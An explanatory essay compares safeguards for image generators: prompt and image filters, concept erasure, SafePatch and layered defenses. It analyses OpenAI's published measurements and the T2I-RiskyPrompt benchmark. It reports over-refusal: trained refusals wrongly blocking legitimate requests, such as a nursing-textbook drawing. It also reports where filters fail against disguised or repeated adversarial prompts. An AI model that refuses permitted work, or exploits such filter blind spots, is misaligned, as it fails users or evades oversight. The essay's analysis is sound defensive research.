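Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. VALOR flags a prompt if its highest similarity to any unsafe phrase exceeds a threshold, so a paraphrase can trigger the filter without containing a forbidden word.

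The other check looks for things that are objectionable only in combination. VALOR has one list of sensitive places and another of inappropriate acts, and flags a prompt that is close to an entry on each list. Zhao and colleagues give the example of pole dancing, which they consider acceptable at a party but not in a session of Congress. A political cartoonist might consider that image acceptable, but the check can express a rule about context that a plain list of words can't. In a test on prompts of this kind, the full system missed 11.2% of the unsafe ones and flagged 6.5% of the harmless ones. Without the comparison to unsafe phrases, it missed 16.6% of the unsafe ones.

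A filter can also work on the generator's own embedding of the prompt. SafeGuider, built by Qi and colleagues, uses the embedding of a marker that Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds to the end of every prompt. The marker's embedding gathers information from all the words before it, and a small three-layer network uses it to judge whether the prompt is safe. Harmless prompts and prompts designed to evade safeguards formed visibly different clusters in this embedding. GuardT2I, which Qi and colleagues also describe, uses a language model to turn the embedding back into ordinary text, which can expose a harmful request in a prompt that looked innocent.

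### Checking the picture

The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion is a fairly simple output filter. As Boykis (2022) explains, it uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into an embedding, then compares it with 17 stored embeddings that represent unsafe concepts. If the cosine similarity to any of them is above a threshold, the checker blocks the picture. Boykis looked into the checker after it blocked a picture of dolphins.

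Each concept has its own threshold, set by hand, according to the code of Bumblebee, a software library that includes a version of the checker. There are also three "sensitive" concepts. The code that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has published shows what they do. A match with one of them doesn't block a picture by itself, but it makes the checker slightly stricter about the 17 unsafe concepts. For each of those, the checker computes

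score = cos(picture, concept) − threshold + extra

where "extra" is 0.01 if the picture matched a sensitive concept and 0 if it didn't. The checker blocks the picture if any score is above zero.

The table shows examples for three pictures, using invented numbers. It uses one unsafe concept with a threshold of 0.200 and one sensitive concept with a threshold of 0.210.

| Picture | Similarity to unsafe concept | Similarity to sensitive concept | Extra | Score | Result |
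|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit photograph | 0.260 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.060 | Blocked |
| Textbook drawing | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Blocked |
| Woman in a garden | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0 | −0.050 | Shown |

The textbook drawing is just under the threshold for the unsafe concept, and the checker blocks it only because of the extra 0.01. If the developer raised that threshold to 0.210, the drawing would score −0.005 and get through, but so would any explicit picture that had scored between 0 and 0.01. Conversely, making the filter stronger increases the chance of blocking harmless images, according to a comment in Hugging Face's code. No threshold would let the checker take into account that the drawing is for nurses.

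Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, chose not to use the checker to judge images in their experiments because it raised too many false alarms. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out that it targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore. They also complained that its developers had documented it poorly, making it hard for others to understand its limits or improve it.

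Later measurements fit this account. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching the checker on reduced the share of unsafe images from 23% to 8% for sexual prompts, but only from 32% to 28% for violent ones. These are failures of one early filter, and at least the lack of documentation was avoidable. But comparing a picture with a fixed list of concepts will always be a crude way to apply a policy.

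### Judging a picture against a written policy

Newer filters use multimodal models, which take an image and the operator's written policy as input and check whether the image breaks the policy. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a model that can handle a new category of harm if the operator adds it to the policy, which reduces the need for retraining. SafeGuard-VL, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), also takes the policy as input, so its verdict on the same image can change with the policy.

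*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models follow the policy they are given. Its benchmark has 2,000 test cases but only 265 pictures, because each picture appears under several policies. All but three are acceptable under at least one policy and forbidden under another. Each policy has one rule for each of seven types of risk, such as nudity or violence, and the filter should block a picture that breaks any of these rules.

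To decide the correct answers, the researchers had three AI models record facts about each picture, such as whether it showed exposed genitals and whether the setting was medical. They used the majority answer for each fact, and a fixed program then applied the policy. The textbook drawing shows exposed genitals in an educational setting. A rule for medical education would allow it, but a strict rule for family products would block it, so a filter can't get both answers right by recognizing nudity alone.

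Most existing models did badly at this. Six specialized image guards got between 47% and 53% of the cases right, about as good as guessing. Song and colleagues therefore trained their own model on pairs of policies that disagree about the same picture. One part of its training loss is

loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)])

where s is how strongly the model favors the answer "unsafe" under each policy, and m is the gap that the researchers want between the two. Suppose that m is 1 and the model gives scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The gap is 0.5, so the loss is also 0.5, and training will widen the gap. A model that ignored the policy would give both cases the same score and always have a loss of m. The larger version of the trained model was right 78% of the time, compared with 89% for people.

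OpenAI uses a similar filter in its commercial service. According to its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a multimodal "safety reasoning model" checks inputs and finished pictures. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 described this model as trained to reason about content policies, and the later card adds that it is trained to reason about the intent behind the prompt. Like the chat model, such a filter could treat the nursing textbook as a reason to allow the drawing, but it can't tell whether the user's claim about the textbook is true.

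### Correcting a picture from outside

A safeguard can be separate from the generator without blocking anything. Meng and colleagues use the name "safety tax" for the damage that changes to the weights do to ordinary pictures. Their alternative, SafePatch, leaves the generator's weights alone and adds a correction at every denoising step:

corrected prediction = generator's prediction + SafePatch's correction

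SafePatch is itself a neural network. It starts as a copy of the part of the denoising network that processes the noisy image, and its connections to the generator start at zero, so it has no effect at first. It takes in the half-finished picture, the prompt, and a short instruction that a language model writes, such as "Add clothes to the person." Another component uses the instruction to identify which regions of the picture need correcting.

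As in AlignGuard, a language model writes a safe version of each unsafe prompt. The generator then draws several pictures from the safe version. Automatic detectors discard unsafe pictures, another model checks that everything harmless in the prompt is still there, and human reviewers make the final selection. Training then adds noise to a chosen picture, gives the generator the original unsafe prompt, and reduces

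‖true noise − generator's prediction − SafePatch's correction‖²

The generator is frozen, so the loss can fall only if SafePatch supplies the difference between the true noise and the generator's prediction. If one value of the true noise is 0.30 and the generator predicts 0.50 (both invented), SafePatch should learn to output −0.20. The researchers also train it on ordinary captioned photographs to teach it to do nothing when a prompt is harmless.

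Meng and colleagues tested SafePatch on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users. Automatic detectors counted the unsafe images. The quality scores come from a separate set of everyday scenes.

| Safeguard | Unsafe images | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 31.28 | 25.22 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 21% | 30.21 | 25.99 |
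| ESD | 20% | 30.41 | 24.58 |
| SafeGen, which changes the attention layers | 11% | 30.61 | 29.96 |
| SafePatch | 7% | 31.46 | 24.90 |

These are good results, but they don't show that every change to the weights greatly degrades a model's other images. ESD has a slightly better FID than SafePatch and loses less than a point of CLIP score. For nudity alone, SafePatch removed 94% of cases, and ESD and SafeGen each removed 93%, so most of SafePatch's advantage lies in other categories. With SafePatch, deliberately evasive prompts about violence still produced unsafe images 24% of the time. Everyday scenes are also a weak test of the central claim, since an edit should do the most damage to pictures closely related to what it removes, such as anatomical drawings.

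SafePatch is an external safeguard by the test of separability, but in other ways it is closer to fine-tuning. The developer has to train a new SafePatch for each generator, and it adds computation to every image. Training it takes little computation compared with retraining a generator, and Meng and colleagues used two high-end consumer graphics cards.

### When the words and the picture disagree

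A prompt filter can interpret a prompt correctly and still be wrong about the picture it will produce. Zhao and colleagues give the example "naked running is forbidden." A language model will recognize this as a prohibition and may well classify it as harmless. But image generators are bad at representing prohibitions, so the result may be a picture of a naked runner. Some single words cause the same problem. "Zombie," for example, is harmless in text but tends to produce gory pictures.

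VALOR deals with the first kind of prompt by analyzing its grammar. If a word such as "not" or "forbidden" applies to something known to cause unsafe pictures, the system rewrites the prompt even though its meaning is innocent. On a set of such ambiguous prompts, this raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of safe images from 90.5% to between 94.5% and 96.9%, depending on which language model rewrote the prompts. The gain looks small partly because most of the images were already safe.

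Filters that use the generator's own embeddings should have less of this mismatch, since they work from the same representation of the prompt. An output filter avoids it altogether because it checks the image and doesn't need to interpret the prompt. The mismatch is therefore a good reason not to rely on prompt filters alone, but it doesn't count against separate filters in general.

### Blocking or rewriting

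The other common complaint is that filters give users a refusal or a black square when they could have had a safe picture. Qi and colleagues point out that people sometimes get unsafe images through careless wording, without meaning any harm. SafeGuider therefore alters the prompt's embedding until its classifier accepts it, while keeping as much of the original meaning as possible.

When one of VALOR's checks flags a prompt, a language model rewrites it, following instructions that depend on the type of problem. The system uses the new prompt only if it passes a further safety check. A separate filter then inspects the generated image. If the image is still unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase asking for an artistic illustration and generates it again.

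On sexual prompts from I2P, VALOR raised the share of safe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 67.9% to 92.7%. RECE, an erasure method, reached 92.9%, but its pictures matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 21.05 against VALOR's 27.69. VALOR also scored higher than the undefended generator, which got 26.70. That is odd for a system that rewrites prompts, and may mean that the researchers compared its pictures with the rewritten prompts rather than the originals. On everyday prompts, VALOR's CLIP score was the same as the undefended generator's. VALOR added about 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt, and in the slowest case it more than doubled the time needed for a picture.

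Rewriting still depends on the filter in front of it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the checks and had the language model rewrite every prompt in their test on social norms, 97.3% of the images were safe, hardly more than the full system's 96.8%, and every harmless prompt was rewritten too. Rewriting also makes false alarms harder to notice. VALOR instructs the language model to remove all nudity, and the published version makes no exception for medicine. If the system flagged the request for the nursing textbook, the textbook's author would probably get an illustration with the anatomy missing, whereas a refusal would have made it clear what went wrong.

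## The case for using both

Companies that host image generators usually train the system to avoid harmful pictures and also put filters around it, so that a harmful picture gets through only if every safeguard fails. This approach is called defense in depth, which is also the first heading in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's precautions from research to public release.

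Each safeguard could make up for some of the other's failures. A generator edited to remove a concept sometimes still draws it, and an output filter might catch the result. A filter sometimes misses a harmful picture, but that matters less if the generator rarely makes one. Using both helps less if they fail on the same requests.

### How miss rates combine

Suppose that several safeguards check a harmful request, and that p₁ is the share of such requests that the first one misses, p₂ the share that the second misses, and so on. If the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one safeguard makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, then

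leak rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together let through 0.1%. Defense in depth is attractive because building three mediocre safeguards may be much easier than building one that is almost perfect.

If the failures aren't independent, the formula needs conditional probabilities:

leak rate = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂) × …

Here M₁ means that the first safeguard misses the request, and P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the second misses a request that the first has missed. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of all harmful requests, but the second misses half of those that get past the first, and the third misses 80% of those that get past both. The leak rate is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%, which is forty times the 0.1% it would be if the misses were independent. The third safeguard only reduces it from 5% to 4%. If all three miss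 exactly the same requests, the leak rate is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

Some kinds of harm probably come close to that extreme. OpenAI acknowledges that someone could use its generator to bully a person with a picture whose meaning only the victim would recognize. Neither the prompt nor the picture reveals the harm, so a safer generator and a better filter would both miss it. Safeguards can also share a weakness because they share a component. In ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, the same safety reasoning model checks the inputs and the finished picture. It has more information for the second check, but if it misinterprets part of the policy, both checks may fail.

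Safeguards complement each other best when they rely on different evidence. OpenAI's protections against sexual images of children, as it described them in 2025, are a good example. One tool compares uploaded pictures with known abuse images. If it confirms a match, OpenAI rejects the picture, bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. That tool can't detect new abuse images, so a classifier looks for them among both uploads and generated pictures. Another classifier blocks generated sexual content that involves minors. A third estimates whether an uploaded picture shows a real-looking child, because at launch OpenAI didn't allow users to edit such pictures.

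OpenAI set that last classifier to answer "child" in doubtful cases, so it mistakes some adults for children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognized 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults, and a fifth of the pictures it labeled as photorealistic children were something else. A young-looking adult might therefore be unable to edit their own portrait.

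Mistakes of this kind accumulate as a developer adds safeguards. A harmful request has to get past all of them, but a harmless one fails if any of them objects. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the shares of permitted requests that each safeguard wrongly blocks, and these errors are independent, then

over-refusal rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Three safeguards that each block 5% of permitted requests would together block 14.3% if their errors were independent, but only 5% if they all blocked the same requests. Ideally, safeguards would miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones. Such shared false alarms may be common in practice. The nursing textbook's drawing, for example, contains words and shapes that could trigger almost any safeguard against nudity.

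### What trained refusals added in GPT-4o

In March 2025 OpenAI measured both sides of this trade-off for GPT-4o's image generation. It tested the prompt and output filters alone, then the same filters together with the chat model's trained refusals. It used three collections of prompts:

- Outside testers ("red teamers") tried to get pictures that broke the rules, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test.
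- OpenAI also generated thousands of synthetic conversations to cover every part of its policy.
- The last collection contained written prompts that reflected real-world use.

The scores below are the shares of cases without each kind of failure, so higher is better in both columns.

| Prompts | Safeguards | No unsafe picture | No wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
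| Human testers | Filters and refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic | Filters and refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic | Filters and refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human testers' prompts, trained refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether both rates refer to the same set of conversations. If they do, that is about five more wrongful refusals for every unsafe picture prevented. On the synthetic prompts, the ratio was more than eleven to one. On realistic prompts, it was one to one, but each rate changed by only three cases in a thousand.

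Whether five to one is a good bargain depends on the picture. Most people would accept a far worse ratio to prevent a sexual image of a child, and many would reject this one for a gory film poster. OpenAI also reported the results for human testers by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Prompts | Unsafe pictures, before → after adding refusals | Wrongful refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
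| Violence, abuse and hate | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | 25 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 4.1% |

The refusals did the most good and the most damage in the violence and hate category. OpenAI's policy there depends heavily on context. It generally allows violence in art and fiction, and hateful symbols in educational material. The company calls these boundaries "challenging," and the chat model evidently misclassified many requests near them, since it made wrongful refusals about two and a half times as common. The filters already handled erotic content well, and adding refusals improved the result by about three conversations out of 364. Twenty-five prompts are too few to say much about illicit activities.

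The chat model can take the earlier conversation into account, but in this design it can only add refusals. Even if it accepts the request for the textbook drawing, the filters can still block it. Using context can therefore reduce the chat model's own wrongful refusals, but not the filters'.

These results measure only what trained refusals add once the filters are in place, so they don't show that refusals do little on their own. OpenAI published no results for refusals without filters. The refusals may well have stopped most of the harmful requests, nearly all of which the filters would have stopped too. In that case, adding filters to a system that already had refusals might have helped just as little. The results also don't measure the effects of data filtering or concept erasure, since the refusals came from the chat model and both versions of the system had the same image-making abilities.

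With filters alone, 7.1% of the realistic prompts led to unsafe results, a higher rate than for the prompts from people trying to break the rules. OpenAI doesn't explain why. It wanted the realistic prompts to represent actual use, but it drew them from across its safety categories, so they probably include far more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does. The filters may also have been better at catching blatant requests than ambiguous ones.

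Small differences in refusal rates matter at large scale. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A new safeguard that wrongly blocked one in every thousand would stop about 4 million images a week.

### Changes to the first layer

OpenAI's description of its first safeguard has changed with each system card. In March 2025, the chat model was the first safeguard and could refuse to start image generation. For Images 2.0, in April 2026, OpenAI described "safety classifiers" that evaluate a request before it reaches the generator. For Images 2.5, in September 2026, it described "LLM-based policy checks," in which a large language model judges whether the request breaks the rules.

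This may be a move from trained refusals toward separate checks, but neither of the later cards states that OpenAI dropped the chat model's refusals. The company may simply have described a different part of the same system. Training still played a role in Images 2.0, whose thinking mode had learned to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The policies these safeguards enforce have also changed, for example on public figures.

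The later layers have changed less. All three versions check the inputs and the finished picture. Images 2.5 also analyzes an uploaded picture together with the prompt to find malicious edits. This is sensible, because a request to change someone's clothes can be harmless or abusive depending on the photograph.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and lists a separate system card for it on the *Deployment safety* page. The Images 2.5 measurements are therefore for a system OpenAI has already replaced.

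### Fewer harmful pictures, but harder to catch

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 show the effect a trained safeguard can have when it comes before the filters. OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit forbidden pictures and ran them in two modes. Instant mode makes the picture directly, while thinking mode reasons about the request first and can use tools such as web search. OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgments from a grading model to decide which pictures broke the rules. It then checked whether each filter would have caught them.

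The table gives the results. Some of the counts come from subtracting OpenAI's published totals from one another.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both the prompt and image filters | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image filter only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt filter only | 60 | 49 |
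| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The results in instant mode largely support defense in depth. The image filter alone would have caught 87% of the forbidden pictures, and the prompt filter alone 77%. Together they would have caught 96%, although their misses overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict. The prompt filter, though weaker, still caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image filter missed.

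The comparison between modes is less encouraging, because the final leak rate was almost the same in both. Thinking mode produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often as the other mode, which OpenAI attributes to its training. But the filters caught only 87.5% of them, down from 96%, so 58 of the 6,944 pictures got through. At the 96% rate, about 18 would have.

The likely explanation is that the trained safeguard stopped the obvious requests and left the subtle ones. This fits the fall in the prompt filter's share of catches from 77% to 48%, since a forbidden picture that gets past the reasoning stage probably came from an innocent-looking prompt. In terms of the formula, the filters' miss rate was about three times as high for requests that had already got past a trained safeguard as it was without one. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two modes also have different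 tools, and OpenAI ran the prompts repeatedly in thinking mode to collect enough forbidden pictures.

The training still achieved something. The filters would have blocked 21% of all the pictures in instant mode and 6% in thinking mode, so thinking mode would have given many more people a safe picture instead of a refusal. OpenAI didn't report how useful those pictures were.

The training would also matter a great deal if the filters stopped working. Without them, instant mode would show a forbidden picture for 22% of these prompts and thinking mode for 6.7%. A leak rate that OpenAI measures while everything is working doesn't reflect this benefit. I think this backup is a better argument for using both approaches than the hope that their miss rates will multiply.

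### Different routes to a low leak rate

OpenAI sorted the results of its adversarial prompts for Images 2.5 into three groups: the system produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the request or the picture, or the user would have seen an unsafe picture. The table shows the results for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 generators. The last column is the number of blocked cases divided by the number of cases that were either blocked or would have shown the user an unsafe picture.

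| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Unsafe pictures get through at similar rates for sexual content and hate, but the system prevents the rest in different ways. Nearly nine out of ten prompts for sexual content ended in a block, while nearly nine out of ten hate prompts ended in a safe picture. Protection against sexual content therefore depends almost entirely on blocking. If the safeguards had blocked only 78% of the unsafe sexual cases, as they did for wrongdoing, about a fifth of the sexual prompts would have produced an unsafe picture.

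It is tempting to credit the generator's training for the safe pictures in the hate category, but several other things could have produced them:

- A prompt may have been too vague to produce anything hateful, or the generator may have misunderstood it.
- Another part of the service may have rewritten the request before the generator received it.
- The picture may have contained a hateful symbol in a context that the policy allows.
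- The automated grader may have missed something, since OpenAI warns that its labels may contain errors.

Filtering the training data may also have helped, and that would count as trained-in safety. The published score can't separate these causes. To measure the generator's contribution, OpenAI would have to send the original prompts straight to it, with every other safeguard switched off, and grade the results.

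The figures for sexual content need the same caution. OpenAI labels as unsafe any adversarial prompt that the safeguards blocked so that no picture appeared. Some of those prompts might have produced a harmless picture, so the 89.1% is weak evidence of what the generator would draw without those safeguards.

Flare, the other Images 2.5 generator, produced safe pictures slightly more often than Sunburst, at 79.4%, but also had a higher leak rate, at 1.41%. The difference may be due to chance, but it is another reason not to judge a whole system by how often its generator produces safe pictures.

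### Limits of OpenAI's tests

OpenAI wrote the policies, chose the prompts, built the safeguards and ran the grader. That doesn't make the results wrong, and an outsider couldn't easily have measured each filter separately. But the company's own figures show how much the leak rate depends on the test. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0 in instant mode in April 2026, and 1.64% when it used Images 2.0 as the baseline for the September tests.

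Sunburst's 1.09% is lower than that baseline, but none of the differences in leak rates between the systems was statistically significant, either overall or in any category. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between two systems on the prompts where their results differed.

Small test samples are part of the case for using both. For sexual content, the leak rates of Sunburst, Flare and Images 2.0 were 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%, which match one, two and four leaks in 193 attempts. If Sunburst leaked once in 193 attempts, its true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be as high as 3%. Sunburst's leak rate for extremism was zero, but the percentages in that category fit a sample of only 39 prompts. A system that leaked 5% of the time would have about a 14% chance of leaking nothing in 39 prompts.

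Testing with a fixed set of prompts also poorly represents a person who keeps trying. In October 2026, outside researchers reported that hosted generators from OpenAI and Google produced nude images despite their safeguards, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). This is compatible with a low leak rate on OpenAI's tests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

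Repeated attempts do leave a record, which gives the provider of a hosted service another chance to intervene. OpenAI described such a safeguard for biological risks in Images 2.0. An expert on biological weapons had found that, in limited cases, the generator's pictures were accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks. In response, OpenAI checked every input and output against a special policy, and used automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse afterward. It suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

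Other safeguards act once a picture is in circulation. OpenAI attaches data about a picture's origin to the file and adds an invisible watermark to the picture. These can help people work out where a picture came from, but they don't stop harmful pictures from being made.

The biggest gap in the recent tests is the lack of data on wrongful refusals. OpenAI reported a wrongful refusal rate for GPT-4o but not for Images 2.0 or 2.5, so the published figures don't show whether the low leak rates of those two models came with more refusals of legitimate requests. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, complains that the company's programming interface rejected image requests that ChatGPT always accepted, even on the "low" moderation setting, but one complaint can't establish how common the problem is.

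## Which approach stops more harmful images

OpenAI's figures describe whole services, so they don't show whether a safer generator or better filters would stop more harmful pictures. Finding out requires testing both kinds of safeguard on the same generator with the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues came closest with T2I-RiskyPrompt, a benchmark of 6,432 prompts that they used to test nine defenses inside the generator and five filter arrangements, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filters did slightly better, but the benchmark favors them in several ways, and the best erasure methods seem to cope better when users disguise their requests.

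### What the benchmark measures

Zhang and colleagues drew up 14 categories of risky picture from the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies. The categories fall into six groups: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. The last two groups include much that most people would not call harmful. A recognizable picture of Elsa from *Frozen* counts as a failure, as does a surreal portrait of Donald Trump. An average over all 14 categories therefore mixes serious harms with pictures that many people would want a service to allow.

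The researchers collected 12,251 prompts, some from older test collections and some written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then rewrote all the prompts to make the risky content clearer. The researchers removed near-duplicates, checked the category labels by hand, and dropped prompts that didn't produce the intended content on two newer generators. For each remaining prompt, they noted what made the pictures risky, such as a visible sword and a fight.

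The judge is a small multimodal model that receives these notes for each prompt and only has to decide whether the picture contains what they describe. This makes its task easier, which probably explains how such a small model reached an accuracy of about 92%. But a picture can be harmful in a way the notes don't mention. If an edited generator left out the sword and drew a corpse, the judge might count the picture as safe.

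The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so a filter could block the drawing for the nursing textbook without hurting its score, and one that blocked every request would get a perfect risk ratio of zero. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the internal defenses damaged ordinary pictures, but they published no false-alarm rates for the filters.

### Comparing like with like

The published results for filters cover all 14 categories, while those for internal defenses cover only six, and the two sets group the prompts differently. But in four categories the undefended generator has exactly the same score in both sets, which suggests the prompts are the same. The table compares the safeguards on those four. Lower scores are better, and a dash means training failed and left an unusable model.

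| Safeguard | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.914 |
| UCE | 0.618 | 0.730 | 0.545 | 0.239 |
| AlignGuard | 0.460 | 0.304 | – | – |
| MACE | 0.190 | 0.096 | 0.281 | 0.005 |
| TRCE | 0.032 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Keyword list | 0.021 | 0.221 | 0.030 | 0.178 |
| Text classifier | 0.013 | 0.276 | 0.588 | 0.307 |
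| Image filter for nudity | 0.172 | 0.837 | 0.823 | 0.912 |
| Q16, a broader image filter | 0.834 | 0.250 | 0.790 | 0.757 |
| All four filters | 0.000 | 0.182 | 0.030 | 0.177 |

Either trained-in safety or external filters can stop nearly all direct requests for explicit pornography. TRCE, an erasure method that fine-tunes the generator, let through 3.2% of the prompts, and the keyword list let through 2.1%. That difference is too small to mean much given the judge's errors. MACE and the image filter for nudity were also close, at 19.0% and 17.2%. With all four filters running, no harmful pictures from explicit prompts got through.

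Neither approach was consistently better in the other three categories. The filters were much better at stopping cartoon characters, but MACE beat them on terrifying content and almost eliminated images of political figures. Averaged over the four categories, the combined filters score 0.097, TRCE 0.137 and MACE 0.143. These averages understate the filters' advantage over the erasure methods. Zhang and colleagues ran separate experiments for sexual, violent and similar content, for copyright, and for politics, so MACE's results appear to come from three different edited generators, whereas the filters covered everything at once.

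Over all 14 categories, the combined filters reduced the average risk ratio from 0.790 to 0.089. There is no equivalent average for the nine internal defenses, whose results depend heavily on the method and the kind of harm. Three of them are guidance methods, which, like filters, can be separated from the model's weights. These barely reduced explicit pornography, with scores between 0.859 and 0.879, but they lowered the score for violence from 0.742 to between 0.179 and 0.245. The six methods that change the weights scored between 0.032 and 0.670 on explicit pornography. A developer's choice of erasure method therefore matters more than the choice between erasure and filtering.

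The test setup matters just as much. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 methods for erasing nudity, violence and horror together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One version of ESD reduced unsafe images by only 5%, MACE by 34%, AdvUnlearn by 71%, and Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting by 92%. In the test by Meng and colleagues, ESD had removed 93% of nudity. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned methods did badly because they rely on settings that suit one concept at a time.

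### Why the keyword list did so well

Surprisingly, a plain list of words was the best single filter, with an average risk ratio of 0.119. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues wrote the list for this benchmark, category by category, after finding that existing lists covered too few of its risks. GPT-4o had also rewritten the prompts to state their risky content plainly, which made them easier to filter. The same list would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests in a real service.

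Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the offensiveness of a prompt's text is a poor guide to whether its pictures will be unsafe. They ran 5,637 prompts from four collections through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three people label each of the 8,015 pictures. They also scored each prompt with software that rates how offensive a text is. The 500 prompts from 4chan, an online forum, all had very high scores, but only 23% of their pictures were unsafe. Thirty prompts written to a template mostly had lower scores, but 76% of their pictures were unsafe.

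The results show that harmful pictures often come from mildly worded prompts, which is where a keyword list is weakest. However, offensive prompts don't always contain listed words. For example, a list of visual terms would ignore an insult that describes nothing a generator can draw.

### Do the filters miss the same prompts?

The filter results can also be used to test whether safeguards fail independently, as the simple formula for defense in depth assumes. For each filter, the table compares the measured leak with the leak expected under independence, which is the undefended risk ratio multiplied by the share of harmful prompts the filter lets through, both averaged over all 14 categories.

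| Filter | Average risk ratio | Share of harmful prompts let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 100% |
| Keyword list | 0.119 | 15% |
| Text classifier | 0.247 | 31% |
| Image filter for nudity | 0.662 | 84% |
| Q16 | 0.510 | 65% |
| All four, if independent | 0.020 | 2.5% |
| All four, as measured | 0.089 | 11% |

The figure for the text classifier is the mean of its 14 category scores. Zhang and colleagues give its average as 0.170, which is the classifier's score for political metaphors and looks like a copying mistake. The measured leak is 4.4 times the prediction based on the corrected mean, but it would be more than six times the 0.014 predicted from their figure.

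Averaging over categories can produce a gap like this even if the filters are independent within each category. Suppose harmful prompts are split evenly between two categories, and two filters both stop everything in the first and nothing in the second. Each filter lets through half of all harmful prompts, so multiplying the averages predicts that 25% will get past both. The actual figure is 50%, because both filters miss the same category.

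This effect is small here. Repeating the calculation separately for each category and then averaging gives a prediction of 0.023, still only about a quarter of the measured leak. The two image filters have largely opposite weaknesses, which partly cancels the effect. One is good at catching pornography and poor at catching nearly everything else, while Q16 misses most pornography but catches much of the violence and drug crime.

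Most of the gap must therefore come from several filters missing the same prompts within a category. The other three filters together caught only about a quarter of what got past the keyword list. On prompts about political figures, they reduced the risk ratio only from 0.178 to 0.177, although the text classifier stopped two-thirds of these prompts when used alone. The classifier was presumably reacting to much the same names and words as the list. The other filters helped more on theft and robbery, where they reduced the ratio from 0.053 to 0.008.

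Some of these shared misses may be errors by the judge. If it wrongly flags a harmless picture, four filters that correctly let the picture through are all counted as failing. The rule of two pictures per prompt also makes the calculation approximate, because the image filters check each picture separately. Allowing for that would, if anything, lower the prediction and widen the gap.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test an edited generator and filters together, so their results don't show whether erasure and filters miss different prompts. The scores for political figures are encouraging, because MACE let through 0.5% of those prompts and the filters let through 17.7%. Most of the prompts that the filters missed would therefore have failed on the edited generator.

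### When users disguise their requests

All the results so far come from undisguised prompts. Zhang and colleagues also tested the filters with five methods of disguising a prompt, and every filter let more harmful images through. Using all four filters together helped, but some disguised prompts still succeeded. The disguise that worked best against the keyword list worked worst against the text classifier, which is a good reason to use both.

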